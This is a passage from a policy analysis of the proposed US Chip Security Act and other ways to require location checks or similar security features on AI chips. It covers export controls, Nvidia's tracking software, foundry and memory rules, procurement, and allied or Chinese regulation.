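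The rule also depends on where the chip is going. The department's October 2023 version covered chips bound for China and certain other countries, as well as chips for companies headquartered in countries under a US arms embargo. A chip shipped directly from Taiwan to a Belgian company's data center in Belgium might not be covered. The Chip Security Act takes its definitions of export and re-export from existing export-control law, so such a chip could fall outside the act too.

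Export controls would be even harder to apply to Chinese chips. In 2020 the United States extended the foreign direct product rule to chips made for Huawei, which stopped TSMC from supplying the company. In May 2025 BIS warned that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips could violate US law, because their makers had probably used American technology without a license.

The United States has more influence over Huawei's foreign customers than over its domestic ones. The warning matters little to a Chinese company that buys from Huawei at home, since US officials can't inspect its data center or seize its chips. It matters more to companies that need American suppliers or banks. Soon after the warning, a Malaysian deputy minister announced a national AI system running on Ascend chips, and her office withdrew the announcement a day later, though it isn't clear that the warning was the reason.

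### What would the Chip Security Act require?

Lawmakers introduced the act in May 2025 and have revised it several times. Representative Bill Huizenga offered a detailed version in June 2026 as an addition to the annual defense bill (Huizenga, 2026, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*). It would require the Secretary of Commerce, within a year of enactment, to mandate a "chip security mechanism" for covered products that are exported, re-exported from one foreign country to another, or transferred within a foreign country.

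The mechanism must make it possible to verify reliably whether someone has illegally diverted the chip to a "destination of concern". These destinations are the countries under a US arms embargo, including China, and any others the Secretary adds. Four kinds of mechanism would qualify:

- periodic audits or inventories at the approved site
- periodic attestations from a US-headquartered company, or another firm the Secretary considers reliable, that all the chips are accounted for
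- location checks that time signals between the chip and a trusted server
- any other method that the Secretary decides can show with significant confidence that nobody has diverted the chip

A vendor could meet the act's requirements without changing the chip, so the act would not be a hardware mandate in the usual sense. Under its interpretation clause, nothing in the act directs the Secretary to require physical changes for location checks, or to require features such as a kill switch that could limit how a chip works. The clause doesn't forbid the Secretary from requiring such features under another power.

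The Secretary could also set different requirements for different regions and companies. A US company that runs its own chips abroad might only have to attest that it still has them, provided it keeps secure control over their operation, repair and disposal. A small cloud company in Southeast Asia might have to accept signal checks and inspections. This is reasonable, since Google is less likely than an unknown reseller to send chips to a smuggler. But in-house chips would then probably face the lightest checks, and competing cloud companies could bear quite different costs.

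Signal timing need not be very precise to rule out diversion to China. No part of mainland China is within 1,500 kilometers of Kuala Lumpur, so a signed reply from the chip to a server there within 10 milliseconds would be enough. Confirming that the chip is in the building named on a license takes much greater precision. An earlier discussion draft by Huizenga (2025), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8*, required a mechanism that permits "location verification". The 2026 version concerns whether someone has diverted the chip to a forbidden country, which is easier to establish.

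### How strict are the deadlines?

If the president signed the June version at the end of 2026, the department would have to publish proposed rules by late September 2027 and final rules by the end of that year. It would first have to report to Congress, within 210 days, on which mechanisms it recommends. The requirement would have to be consistent with those recommendations and use techniques that were feasible when the act became law. A Secretary who doubted that signal checks work could recommend only audits.

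In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) compares the version that a House committee approved in March 2026 with the original bill. Rehman has no legal training, but the changes are easy to see in the text. Together with Huizenga's two drafts, they show Congress giving the department more time and discretion:

| Version | Deadline for the first mechanisms | Reports of diversion or tampering | Stronger mechanisms later |
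| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| May 2025 | 180 days | Required within 180 days | Required if officials identify them |
| August 2025 | One year | Required within one year | Required if officials identify them |
| March 2026 | One year | Required in the final rule | Optional |
| June 2026 | One year | Optional in the final rule | Optional |

In the later versions, the department has up to two years to assess possible improvements and up to another two to require them. Rehman points out that stronger mechanisms might therefore not become mandatory until about four years after enactment.

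Rehman's other main objection is that the bill calls for "periodic" audits instead of random ones. A company that knows when inspectors are coming can borrow chips, or bring in equipment that only looks right, as prosecutors allege happened in the Super Micro case.

How inspectors choose the chips also matters. Suppose a company bought 10,000 chips and diverted 500 of them. If inspectors pick 50 serial numbers at random from the vendor's sales records and ask to see those chips, they have a 92 percent chance of picking at least one that is missing. If they pick 50 chips from the racks instead, they won't detect the diversion, because the sample can only include chips that are still there.

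The department could also keep a record of every covered chip sent abroad, including its location and current user. It could require designers, manufacturers, sellers and distributors to supply the information. Rehman argues that this record should be compulsory, partly because it could help verify a future treaty.

A complete record would make audits more useful, but the department might struggle to maintain one. The Congressional Budget Office expects the act to add work for about 10 full-time employees, at a cost of $12 million through 2031. If vendors exported a million covered chips a year, each employee would have 100,000 new chips to record annually. The department would have to rely on vendors and operators to report honestly.

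### Which chips would escape?

The June version applies to products in categories 3A090 and 4A090, some related categories and "functionally equivalent" products, but only if they are designed or marketed for data centers. It excludes ordinary central processors and network switches. A company that only manufactures chips to other firms' designs does not have to add the mechanism, so the obligation falls on firms such as Nvidia and AMD, not TSMC.

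| Chip and use | Would the June version apply? |
| --- | --- |
| Nvidia or AMD chip in a Texas data center | No |
| The same chip shipped from the United States to Malaysia | Yes |
| Google TPU used by Google in Iowa | No |
| Google TPU shipped from the United States to a Google site in Finland | Yes, though an attestation could be enough |
| Foreign-designed chip sent from Taiwan to Belgium | Possibly not, if US jurisdiction doesn't reach it |
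| Gaming card that someone installs in a server | No |
| Huawei chip used in China | Little or no practical effect |

The largest exemption is for chips in the United States, where much of the world's AI computing takes place. This exemption makes sense because the act is meant to stop smuggling to China. Lawmakers would also probably face much stronger opposition if they required location checks on domestic data centers. But an agreement to monitor all large AI training would need a different law for chips in the United States.

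The data-center limit could create the same problem as the word "primarily" in the Audio Home Recording Act. Some gaming cards already exceed the 4,800 threshold, and people have rebuilt them for use in servers. The June version would let a vendor sell such a card abroad without a security mechanism if the vendor neither designed nor marketed it for data centers. The Secretary would have to keep revising the definition, but only to keep it limited to data-center products.

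The mechanism would be useless on a Huawei chip in China. China is a destination of concern, so a check would only confirm that the chip was where it was expected to be. The act could matter more if Huawei began selling many chips in other countries, but Huawei would have to cooperate with a US requirement, and it has little reason to.

Congress has anticipated the problem of foreign vendors that don't comply. Under the June version, the Secretary would have to compare the competitiveness of foreign and US chips every year. The Secretary could waive the requirements after finding that they unduly burden US competitiveness, that they are inconsistent with national security, and that existing powers can't deal with the volume of foreign chips outside the rules. Congress would get 30 days' notice and a quantitative analysis.

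Huizenga's 2025 draft would have let the Secretary respond first by applying a foreign direct product rule to foreign AI chips, and grant a waiver only if that failed. The June version drops this explicit power. This may matter less than it seems, because the department wrote its current foreign direct product rules under general export-control law, and the waiver still requires a finding that this law isn't enough. Even so, if enough buyers switched to chips outside US control, the United States might stop requiring location checks on the chips it can control.

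### Objections and replies

The Semiconductor Industry Association, the main US chip makers' group, argues that the requirements are untested and may be infeasible, that they would be costly, and that they would damage customers' trust in American chips. The first objection has become weaker. Representative Foster said that Nvidia privately considered tracking feasible. He had an interest in saying so because he supports the bill, but Nvidia's use of location checks on more than 100,000 chips also suggests that tracking is feasible. The June version of the bill also requires only techniques that are feasible on the date of enactment.

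The cost estimates don't settle how much vendors would spend. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that the mandate on companies without a license would cost less than $214 million a year, but that mandate only requires them to answer the department's requests for information. The office didn't estimate what licensed exporters would spend on audits or location checks, because it treats them as conditions of a license. Signal checks would be cheap for a large vendor, but inspections at hundreds of sites might be expensive.

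The objection about trust is the strongest of the three. In August 2025 Nvidia argued publicly that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", because hackers could exploit them, according to Export Compliance Daily (2025). A location check doesn't need a kill switch, and the act doesn't call for one. But even without one, a foreign customer may object to sending any information to a US vendor if the US government can then demand it.

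Supporters mostly emphasize the security benefit. FDD Action's *H.R. 3447 / S. 1705, Chip Security Act* (2026) argues that China has repeatedly obtained US chips through smuggling and used them for its AI models. When the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill in March, its chairman, Brian Mast, said the country needed confidence that exported chips wouldn't reach the Chinese military. The vote was 42 to 0, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*.

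Smuggling almost certainly occurs, although nobody knows its full extent. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee on December 3, 2026 that he believed smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China. He maintained that Nvidia had complied with export controls (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). The existing license system therefore keeps law-abiding companies from shipping to China but misses some of what their customers do later.

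### Where does the bill stand?

In July 2026 lawmakers moved to put the Chip Security Act and two other measures into the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense bill. Beijing called the plan a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). House and Senate leaders later agreed to include all three measures. On December 3 Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval the plan needed.

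The final text had not been published by December 4, when Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, cited a Bloomberg report that it could appear within days. Congress may have changed the bill since the June version. Faisal describes the Chip Security Act as requiring either location tracking or inventory monitoring, so Congress has apparently kept the choice of mechanisms. Senator Elizabeth Warren, who supports the measures, said that "any chip that leaves the United States should be tagged", but a law that accepts inventory monitoring would not necessarily require any chip to be tagged.

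The AI Overwatch Act would bar sales to China of chips in the class of Nvidia's Blackwell for at least 18 months and give Congress 30 days to block licenses for other advanced chips. The MATCH Act would restrict sales of chipmaking equipment. Nvidia lobbied in 2025 to keep a similar measure out of the defense bill, but it now says it has confidence in Congress to set export limits.

### What does Nvidia require of its customers?

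Three days before the hearing, Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software. The software collects data from the operator's servers and measures communication delays to check whether the chips are at authorized sites, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Customers can use it to verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits. The software is free and also monitors whether the chips are working properly.

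Nvidia has given no start date, list of covered models or penalty for refusing (Voltgrid News, *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs*, 2026). The penalty could be a refusal to sell, or something milder. In Southeast Asia, Nvidia reportedly made joining its monitoring program a condition of official partner status (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*). Losing that status would hurt a cloud company, but the company might still be able to buy Nvidia chips from a reseller.

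Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology estimates that signal timing can locate a chip to within about 20 miles at best. At the speed of light, a signal covers that distance and back in about 0.2 milliseconds, so even a small network delay can spoil the estimate. Accuracy of 20 miles is enough to tell whether a chip is in Malaysia or China, but not to tell many neighboring data centers apart, including some in Singapore from others just across the strait in Malaysia.

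Signed attestation would make the results harder to fake, but Voltgrid News reports that Nvidia supports it only on its two newest generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. Checks on older H100 and H200 chips, which are still valuable to smugglers, would have to rely on weaker evidence. Nvidia says it will continue to inspect customers' sites after delivery, which could catch some owners who fake a chip's location.

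AMD and Nvidia both need a license to export chips above the thresholds, but Nvidia can't make AMD ask its buyers for location data. If AMD asks for less than Nvidia does, buyers that plan to divert chips have the strongest reason to switch to AMD, so Nvidia could lose some of these buyers without reducing smuggling by the same amount.

Several things limit this switching. Many AI companies have written their software for Nvidia's chips and would have to adapt it, and AMD may not have enough chips to supply them. Some customers may even welcome Fleet Intelligence if it helps them get a license. In *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026), Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at the server company International Computer Concepts, said the company would adopt the tool if promising to use it helped get exports to Malaysia approved.

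The government could turn one vendor's rule into a common one. If BIS gave faster approval to any exporter whose customers used a reliable location check, AMD would have a commercial reason to offer one. A legal requirement on every covered export would go further, because a neocloud could no longer avoid the check by choosing another US vendor.

### The remote-access rule

A Chinese company can rent chips in another country instead of smuggling them. In November 2026 BIS issued a rule aimed at this practice. According to Martin, the rule requires a license to export advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, which BIS considers to have a higher than normal risk of diversion. The law firm Morrison Foerster says the rule, in effect since November 19, requires licenses for advanced chips used in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies.

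This is in effect a market-access condition on data centers. The control still applies to the export of the chip, but the exporter's license depends on who will use the computing power. No chip feature can show that, since a location check can confirm that a server is in Malaysia but not who is renting it. The exporter and the officials have to examine the data center's customers, contracts and perhaps usage records.

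Because the rule covers a class of chips, a data center can't avoid it by choosing AMD instead of Nvidia. The rule should also cover a US company's in-house chips if they exceed the thresholds and go to one of the five countries Martin lists. Nvidia has said it will apply the rule worldwide, not just to those five.

The rule could have a large effect. Unnamed sources told The Business Times that Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, expected the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it lost all access to overseas Nvidia chips.

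A Chinese company might still get around the rule by renting through a front company in a third country. It could also split its work among several data centers so that none supplied a significant amount. Detecting this splitting would require data centers to share information with each other or report it to a regulator that could combine it.

The burden falls partly on customers who have done nothing wrong. Rudometkin told Martin that Malaysian clients who had already passed background checks now face additional review, and he worried about "vilifying an entire region". A slow review can be expensive even when it ends in approval, because AI chips lose value quickly as newer ones appear.

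The rule may also need firmer legal support. Nvidia has asked Congress to authorize it by statute, and the AI Overwatch Act includes language on remote access. Export law mainly covers the movement of goods, software and technology, but the chips don't move when a Malaysian data center rents computing time to a Chinese company. BIS strengthens its claim to authority over the data center by attaching the condition to the original shipment. It has no such shipment to license when a data center buys chips from Huawei, unless it can bring those chips under the foreign direct product rule and persuade someone outside China to obey.

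## Which other conditions could reach the vendors that export controls miss?

Export controls don't cover the AI chips that American companies install in the United States, and they have little effect on chips that Huawei makes and sells in China. Other conditions could cover more of the market, but which chips each one would cover depends on who designs them, who manufactures them and where their owners use them.

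### The vendors and their shares

Analysts often measure AI chips in H100-equivalents, because one chip can be many times as powerful as another. One H100-equivalent is the peak number of 8-bit operations per second listed in the Nvidia H100's specifications. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* cautions that real performance can differ from chips' specifications.

Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* gives shipments for the last quarter of 2025:

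| Designer | H100-equivalents shipped | Share of the five |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nvidia | 2.96 million | 65.5 percent |
| Google | 976,000 | About 22 percent |
| AMD | 226,000 | 5 percent |
| Amazon | 221,000 | 5 percent |
| Huawei | 132,000 | 3 percent |

Hindustan Times' *Nvidia’s rivals, from AMD to Google* (2026) put Nvidia's share of AI computing power at about three-fifths in November 2026. Google seems to have kept pace with the market. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Broadcom shipped TPUs equivalent to 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, double the second-quarter amount, while new capacity across the industry doubles about every nine months. At the industry's rate, total shipments would have reached about 9 million H100-equivalents by the third quarter, and TPUs would still have made up about 22 percent of them.

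Some sources give Nvidia a much larger share. *英伟达，“护城河”遭围攻* (2026), a survey of Nvidia's competitors by the Chinese business site 虎嗅网, puts it at about 90 percent of the accelerator market. That figure probably includes mainly chips that companies sell to others, and so leaves out most of Google's.

In-house chips supply too much of the world's AI computing power to ignore. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google owned about 5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, roughly a quarter of the world total, and that its TPUs provided almost 4 million of them. TPUs alone therefore supplied nearly a fifth of the world's AI computing power. Amazon, Microsoft and Meta also design chips, but Nvidia supplied most of the computing power they had acquired by then.

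Many smaller designers are entering the market. Jon Peddie Research counted about 150 companies developing more than 200 AI chip designs, 虎嗅网 reports. Broadcom has started shipping OpenAI's own chip, according to CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results*.

TechNode's *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026) reports, using figures from the research firm IDC, that Nvidia had 34 percent of China's market for data-center AI chips in the first half of 2026 and Huawei had 28 percent. 凤凰网's *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34% 出货量同比降44%* (2026), which covers the same figures, adds that Alibaba's chip unit T-Head had 7 percent, Cambricon 5 percent, Baidu's Kunlunxin 4 percent and Hygon 3 percent. Nvidia shipped 678,000 chips, 44 percent fewer than a year earlier, while Huawei's shipments rose from just over 300,000 to 572,000.

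Epoch AI found that Huawei overtook Nvidia as China's main source of new AI computing power in 2025, when official Nvidia exports paused. This finding and IDC's cover different periods, and IDC counts chips without saying how powerful they are. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, not counting smuggled chips and capacity rented abroad.

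### Chips that nobody sells

A ban on sales would miss most of Google's TPUs, because Google keeps the chips in its own buildings and rents time on them to cloud customers.

Google does acquire its TPUs through an earlier sale. According to Epoch AI, it designs the overall architecture and buys the chips from Broadcom, which does the physical design and orders them from TSMC. A law that applied to every transfer of a chip would cover Broadcom's deliveries to Google, but one like the television tuner law, which covers sets intended for sale to the public, would not. Even the broader law might not apply if Google ordered directly from TSMC, because Google would then be buying a manufacturing service.

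A sales rule would also treat identical chips differently. Google and Amazon have started selling some of their chips to other companies. TPUs that Anthropic bought for its own data center would need the feature, but TPUs that it rented from Google would not. The rule would encourage renting and favor the largest cloud companies. Lawmakers could avoid this by regulating manufacture, import or use.

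### Foundries, packaging and memory

Google, Amazon and the start-ups don't own advanced chip factories. A foundry, usually TSMC, makes their processors. A packaging plant then joins each processor to stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which supplies data fast enough to keep the processor busy. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all of this memory.

The Commerce Department already uses foundries and packaging plants as control points. In 2024 the research firm TechInsights found a TSMC-made chip inside a Huawei AI processor. TSMC had stopped supplying Sophgo, a Chinese design company whose order matched the part. Sophgo denied doing business with Huawei. A foundry that knows only its immediate customer can evidently end up supplying someone else.

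The department responded in January 2025 with a rule requiring foundries and packaging companies to presume that a processor made with a 16-nanometer or more advanced process is a controlled AI chip. They can set the presumption aside if the designer is on an approved list or meets certain other conditions, or if the foundry or an approved packaging company confirms that the finished chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors (an H100 has 80 billion). Starting in 2027, the limit rises for chips without HBM.

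In May 2025 the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the AI Diffusion Rule, a much broader rule on chip exports issued the same week as the foundry rule. The announcement didn't cover the foundry rule, which appears to still be in force.

The foundry rule identifies powerful chips and unfamiliar customers, but it doesn't require the chips to have any particular feature. To turn it into a hardware mandate, the government could forbid foundries from making an AI chip unless its designer had a certificate for the design. An approved laboratory would test samples, as in type approval, and the foundry would only have to check the certificate. TSMC itself couldn't easily judge a location check, since much of it depends on firmware and keys that the designer controls.

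Chip space is probably not a serious obstacle, even for more ambitious features. Ansari describes a proposal for small security blocks that would each let the chip work only within a licensed usage allowance. Each block would need fewer than 40,000 transistors, so ten thousand blocks would use at most 400 million, or 0.5 percent of the transistors in an H100.

Such a condition would cover chips from Nvidia, AMD and nearly every start-up with an advanced design, as well as the cloud companies' in-house chips. But the present rule determines whether a chip needs an export license, and a TPU shipped from Taiwan to Iowa generally doesn't need one. Congress could also ban importing uncertified AI chips or manufacturing them in the United States, where TSMC also has a factory. Covering a chip shipped from Taiwan to Belgium would still require either a broader claim of American jurisdiction or a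 law in Taiwan.

The government could also put the duty on design partners. Broadcom, an American company, supplies custom chips to Google and OpenAI. Amazon develops Trainium with help from Marvell and Alchip, according to Epoch AI. A condition on these firms would be easier to enforce than one on dozens of start-ups, but a large cloud company could bring the work in-house.

Even fewer companies make high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Since the end of 2024 the United States has required a license to send advanced HBM to China, including some made in foreign factories. A similar rule could bar SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron from supplying HBM for any chip without the feature. But this would miss chips that don't use HBM, such as the AI processors Groq and Cerebras have built that rely on memory within the chip. A memory condition would therefore work best as a second check on designers that a foundry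 had missed.

Regulators could detect some violations by comparing a company's component orders with the number of chips it certifies. Epoch AI has estimated, mostly without access to company records, how much of the world's advanced chip production, packaging and HBM goes into chips from Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon. A regulator that could demand those records would have a much better chance of noticing that a company had bought memory for 500,000 chips but certified only 400,000.

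### Did California's phone law spread?

California's experience with stolen phones is an encouraging example of one market's rule affecting others, though the conditions were unusually favorable.

In August 2014 California enacted Senate Bill 962, which applied to smartphones manufactured on or after July 1, 2015 and sold in the state. Each phone had to let its owner make its essential functions unusable by a thief, even after a factory reset. The phone had to prompt the owner to turn this on during setup, but the owner could decline. Anyone who knowingly sold a noncompliant phone at retail faced a penalty of $500 to $2,500 per phone. The law exempted second-hand sales and older models that the maker couldn't reasonably re-engineer.

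About one in eight Americans lived in California, and the major phone makers offered the feature nationwide. A separate California version would have complicated production and distribution for little benefit, since the feature was mostly software.

California's law deserves only part of the credit. Apple had introduced Activation Lock in September 2013, almost a year earlier. In April 2014 the major phone makers and carriers promised to offer anti-theft tools on new phones from July 2015. Minnesota passed its own law that May, and Google added a lock similar to Apple's to Android in March 2015. Pressure from prosecutors and the threat of legislation may have encouraged the voluntary promise, so the whole campaign probably mattered more than the California law itself. The law's clearest contribution was to require the prompt during setup, which the industry had not promised.

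The phone feature spread partly because phone owners benefited from it and because Apple and Google controlled the software on nearly all smartphones. The owner of an AI chip, by contrast, may see a location check as a nuisance or a security risk. A vendor could also satisfy an American rule by shipping the same chip everywhere and turning on the check only in the United States.

A single American state would also have less power over AI chips than over phones. Shops can't easily serve Californians without selling phones in California, but a cloud company can put its next data center in Texas and still serve them. A federal law would be much harder to avoid.

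### A federal rule on use

Congress could forbid companies to operate a large AI data center in the United States unless its chips had the required feature, whether the operator had bought, rented or designed them. Like vehicle registration, the rule could require the operator to record its chips and prove that each one complied before putting it into service.

A U.S. rule on operators could cover most of the world's large AI systems. *The Open-Weight Paradox* cites 2025 data that put about three-quarters of the world's GPU cluster performance in the United States and about 15 percent in China, though the data don't cover every cluster. The number of operators would also be manageable, since Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Some of that computing power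 is in other countries, where a U.S. rule wouldn't apply.

No federal law imposes such a condition. The nearest precedent was President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which called for reports on computing clusters with very fast internal networks and a capacity above 10²⁰ operations per second (about 50,000 H100s at their 8-bit rate). Ansari argues that the order showed that reporting is practical. But the order is weak evidence for a mandate on chip features, because President Trump revoked it in January 2025 and reporting a cluster's size is much easier than certifying every chip in it. A mandate with the same threshold would also let an operator run 49,000 noncompliant H100s.

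Data centers of this size are hard to hide because they need so much electricity. Ansari notes that utilities already meter this power and that infrared images can reveal undeclared sites by their heat. But neither method shows which chips are inside, and both could flag a center that runs climate simulations. Officials could use power records to find undeclared sites, then inspect the chips.

A company might respond by building abroad. Any chips it shipped from the United States would then fall under export controls, so the two conditions would complement each other. The main gap would be chips that went straight from a foreign factory to a foreign data center.

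### Communications law and procurement

A data-center server produces radio energy and has to meet the FCC's interference limits. The FCC's statute covers manufacture and use as well as sale, so a company can't avoid it by using its servers in-house instead of selling them. Equipment authorization therefore looks like an existing condition that could reach in-house chips.

But the Commission probably can't require location checks under its present powers. A location check has nothing to do with interference, and the court's 2005 broadcast flag decision suggests that the Commission would need a specific statute. If Congress wanted someone outside the company to examine AI servers before they're sold, it would also have to move them from suppliers' declarations to certification.

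The FCC's new component rule might not cover an AI server with Huawei chips, because such a server might not count as telecommunications or video surveillance equipment. Where the rule does apply, it excludes Huawei's components and gives Huawei no way to sell them by adding a feature.

Government purchasing rules could cover in-house chips without a general ban. In December 2022 the Defense Department chose Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle for cloud contracts worth up to $9 billion in total. Agencies could require location checks on the chips that run their work. But the companies could comply by setting aside a few approved data centers, so the requirement would affect only a small part of their fleets.

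Section 889 of the defense act passed in 2018 stops federal agencies from buying Huawei and ZTE equipment. Since August 2020, it has also stopped agencies from contracting with companies that use such equipment as an important part of any system, even for work unrelated to the contract. Congress could write the same kind of rule for AI chips that lack a location check. Google would then have to add the check to its TPUs everywhere or give up its federal contracts.

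A federal procurement condition would give the large cloud companies a strong incentive to comply, but a weak one to Meta, which sells no general cloud service, and to start-ups with no federal customers. A company could also leave the federal market if complying cost more than its contracts were worth. Existing procurement law does more to exclude Chinese vendors. From December 2027, another law will bar agencies from buying products that contain chips from China's SMIC, YMTC or CXMT.

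Private cloud buyers could make similar demands, as Microsoft and Google may be doing with the Caliptra security design. But they would have little reason to impose a costly condition on their in-house chips.

### Drivers, firmware and models

Chips need software to work, so a condition on software can affect chips already in service. Nvidia's data-center GPUs load firmware that Nvidia has digitally signed. Nvidia could put a location check in a new version and refuse support to owners who didn't install it. Those owners could keep using the old version unless the chip was designed to require regular updates.

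Although this gives Nvidia power over its customers, it doesn't give anyone power over Nvidia. PC makers depended on Microsoft for Windows, whereas the main AI chip vendors write their own drivers. Much of the software that runs on top of the drivers, such as the popular AI framework PyTorch, is open source, so its developers can't withhold it from a vendor. Google is both the supplier and the main user of TPU software. Huawei also has its own system, CANN.

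The government could require each vendor to withhold updates from noncompliant chips. This would work best against customers of Nvidia and AMD who need the latest software. It would do little about in-house chips, because their maker would be withholding updates from itself.

Access to AI models could in theory push vendors to add the feature, as access to films did for makers of DVD players. If leading developers allowed their models to run only on chips with the feature, cloud companies would have a strong reason to buy those chips. Anthropic and OpenAI rent nearly all their computing power, so they could require this in their contracts. But they need all the capacity they can get and would gain little from enforcing the requirement.

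The supply of other models would also weaken the condition. *The Open-Weight Paradox* reports that Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, hosted more than two million public models by 2025. Anyone can download one and run it on any hardware powerful enough, whereas there was no comparable supply of unprotected Hollywood films for DVD players.

### A common rule among chip-producing allies

The United States can influence foreign foundries through its control of equipment and software, but the governments of the countries where those foundries operate could regulate them more directly. If Taiwan, South Korea, Japan, the Netherlands and the United States adopted the same requirement, a designer couldn't avoid it by moving an order from TSMC to Samsung. A chip shipped from Taiwan to Belgium, for example, would need the required feature under Taiwanese law.

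*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement" that would let a country import the most advanced chips only if an international agency had certified the country's regulation of frontier AI. The agreement would begin with a unique identifier for each chip and a shared registry. Members would then track changes of ownership, carry out random audits and eventually require features on the chips themselves.

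The order is sensible because a registry would help with location checks and audits even if the more difficult features didn't work out. The proposal also gives importing countries a reason to cooperate. A government that wanted advanced chips would have to supervise its own AI companies, so the condition would bind states as well as vendors.

Belfield's argument depends on concentrated production. He writes that many steps in the AI supply chain have one to three companies, while each of the nuclear-related goods that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has six to 59 manufacturers. He also assumes that the most advanced AI will keep needing more computing power. If developers learned to train such systems on fewer chips, or on small groups of chips in many places, a country could more easily do without the controlled imports.

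The allies have coordinated before, when Japan and the Netherlands introduced their own controls on advanced chipmaking equipment in 2023 after American pressure. But those controls restricted sales to a rival, while a feature mandate would apply to the allies' best customers. Each government would also be tempted to wait for the others, because a country without the mandate might attract orders. For now, TSMC's lead would limit how many customers could switch, which makes Taiwan the most important participant.

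The Wassenaar Arrangement, through which 42 countries coordinate export controls, is a poor fit because it works by consensus and includes Russia but not Taiwan. A smaller agreement among chip-producing countries would be quicker, though governments without chip industries might reasonably object to rules they had no part in writing.

### What could bind Chinese makers?

SMIC, a Chinese foundry that relies heavily on foreign machines, makes Huawei's most advanced chips. The United States has restricted sales of advanced chipmaking equipment to China since October 2022, and the Dutch government has not allowed ASML to sell its most advanced lithography machines there. SMIC instead uses older lithography and repeats some steps, which is slower and tends to produce more faulty chips.

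The MATCH Act, which congressional leaders have agreed to include in the defense bill, covers this equipment. As introduced in 2026, it would press allies to match American restrictions and would extend US controls to their companies' products if they didn't. Its targets include machines that China can't yet replace, such as ASML's older immersion lithography systems, and the servicing of machines already in Chinese factories. Servicing matters because these machines need regular maintenance and spare parts. The final version in the defense bill may differ.

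Such a law could reduce the number of Chinese AI chips, but it wouldn't add a feature to any of them. Huawei shipped 572,000 chips in the first half of 2026. If equipment shortages cut that rate by a third, it would still ship about 760,000 a year, and none would have a location check that the United States could rely on.

Restricting production can make a feature harder to require. A market-access condition offers something in return for compliance, as the DVD license offered decryption keys. If SMIC could buy machines on condition that its AI chips contained the feature, it would have a reason to consider including it. A complete ban removes that reason and encourages Chinese customers to support domestic toolmakers. The ban may still be worthwhile for a government that mainly wants to slow China's AI development, which is a different goal from requiring the feature.

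Beijing has treated tracking in American chips as a security threat. In July 2025, its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in the H20, citing calls by US lawmakers for tracking functions in exported chips. In September, the Financial Times reported that the regulator had told large technology companies to stop buying Nvidia's RTX Pro 6000D chip. In November, Reuters reported that the government had told state-funded data centers to use only domestic AI chips.

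Chinese companies also need approval to import Nvidia chips that US rules allow, according to China Money Network's *Huawei Gains Ground in China’s AI Chip Market, Nvidia’s Share Falls* (2026). China therefore has its own market-access condition, which it could use to refuse chips with an American location check. Vendors might then face a US requirement to include a feature that China prohibits.

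Nvidia still shipped 678,000 chips to China in the first half of 2026, despite suspicion of tracking. Beijing also wants to build up its own chip industry, so it isn't possible to tell how much of its policy comes from fear of backdoors. It would probably favor domestic chips even if Nvidia could prove that its chips had no backdoors.

Only a Chinese rule, or an agreement that China joined, could impose the feature on chips made and used in China. China's Cybersecurity Law requires certain network equipment to pass a security test or certification before sale, and the official list includes some powerful servers. The government could use this law to add a requirement for AI chips, including those from Huawei and Cambricon and the in-house chips of Alibaba and Baidu.

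A purely Chinese system would report to Chinese authorities. To reassure other countries, an agreement would have to let them check the results, perhaps through inspections or a jointly designed device. Ansari argues that such hardware doesn't have to be unbreakable, as long as inspectors can detect tampering. The International Atomic Energy Agency uses seals and cameras at nuclear sites for the same purpose. This standard is more realistic than perfect security, but it depends on China admitting inspectors and on other governments responding to any tampering found.

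### Is the opportunity closing?

Ansari warns that chip manufacturing may not stay concentrated long enough for the more ambitious features. If work on on-chip metering began now, it would be in widespread use between mid-2032 and the end of 2034, according to an estimate Ansari cites, which includes four years for it to spread. By then China might make competitive chips without foreign equipment, and more foundries elsewhere might be able to produce advanced designs.

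Huawei's growth supports the first part of this warning, as does IDC's finding that nine of the 11 Chinese makers it tracks shipped more chips than a year earlier. A condition on TSMC already has little effect on the chips Huawei orders from SMIC, so the opportunity may have closed for those chips.

The argument is weaker outside China. The number of chip designers is rising quickly, but most still order from the same foundry and need memory from the same three companies. New factories in Arizona and Japan spread production across more countries, but many of them belong to TSMC. A mandate on foundries could therefore cover hundreds of new designs by regulating only a few companies. Simple location checks also need much less development than metering, so they don't have to wait until the 2030s.

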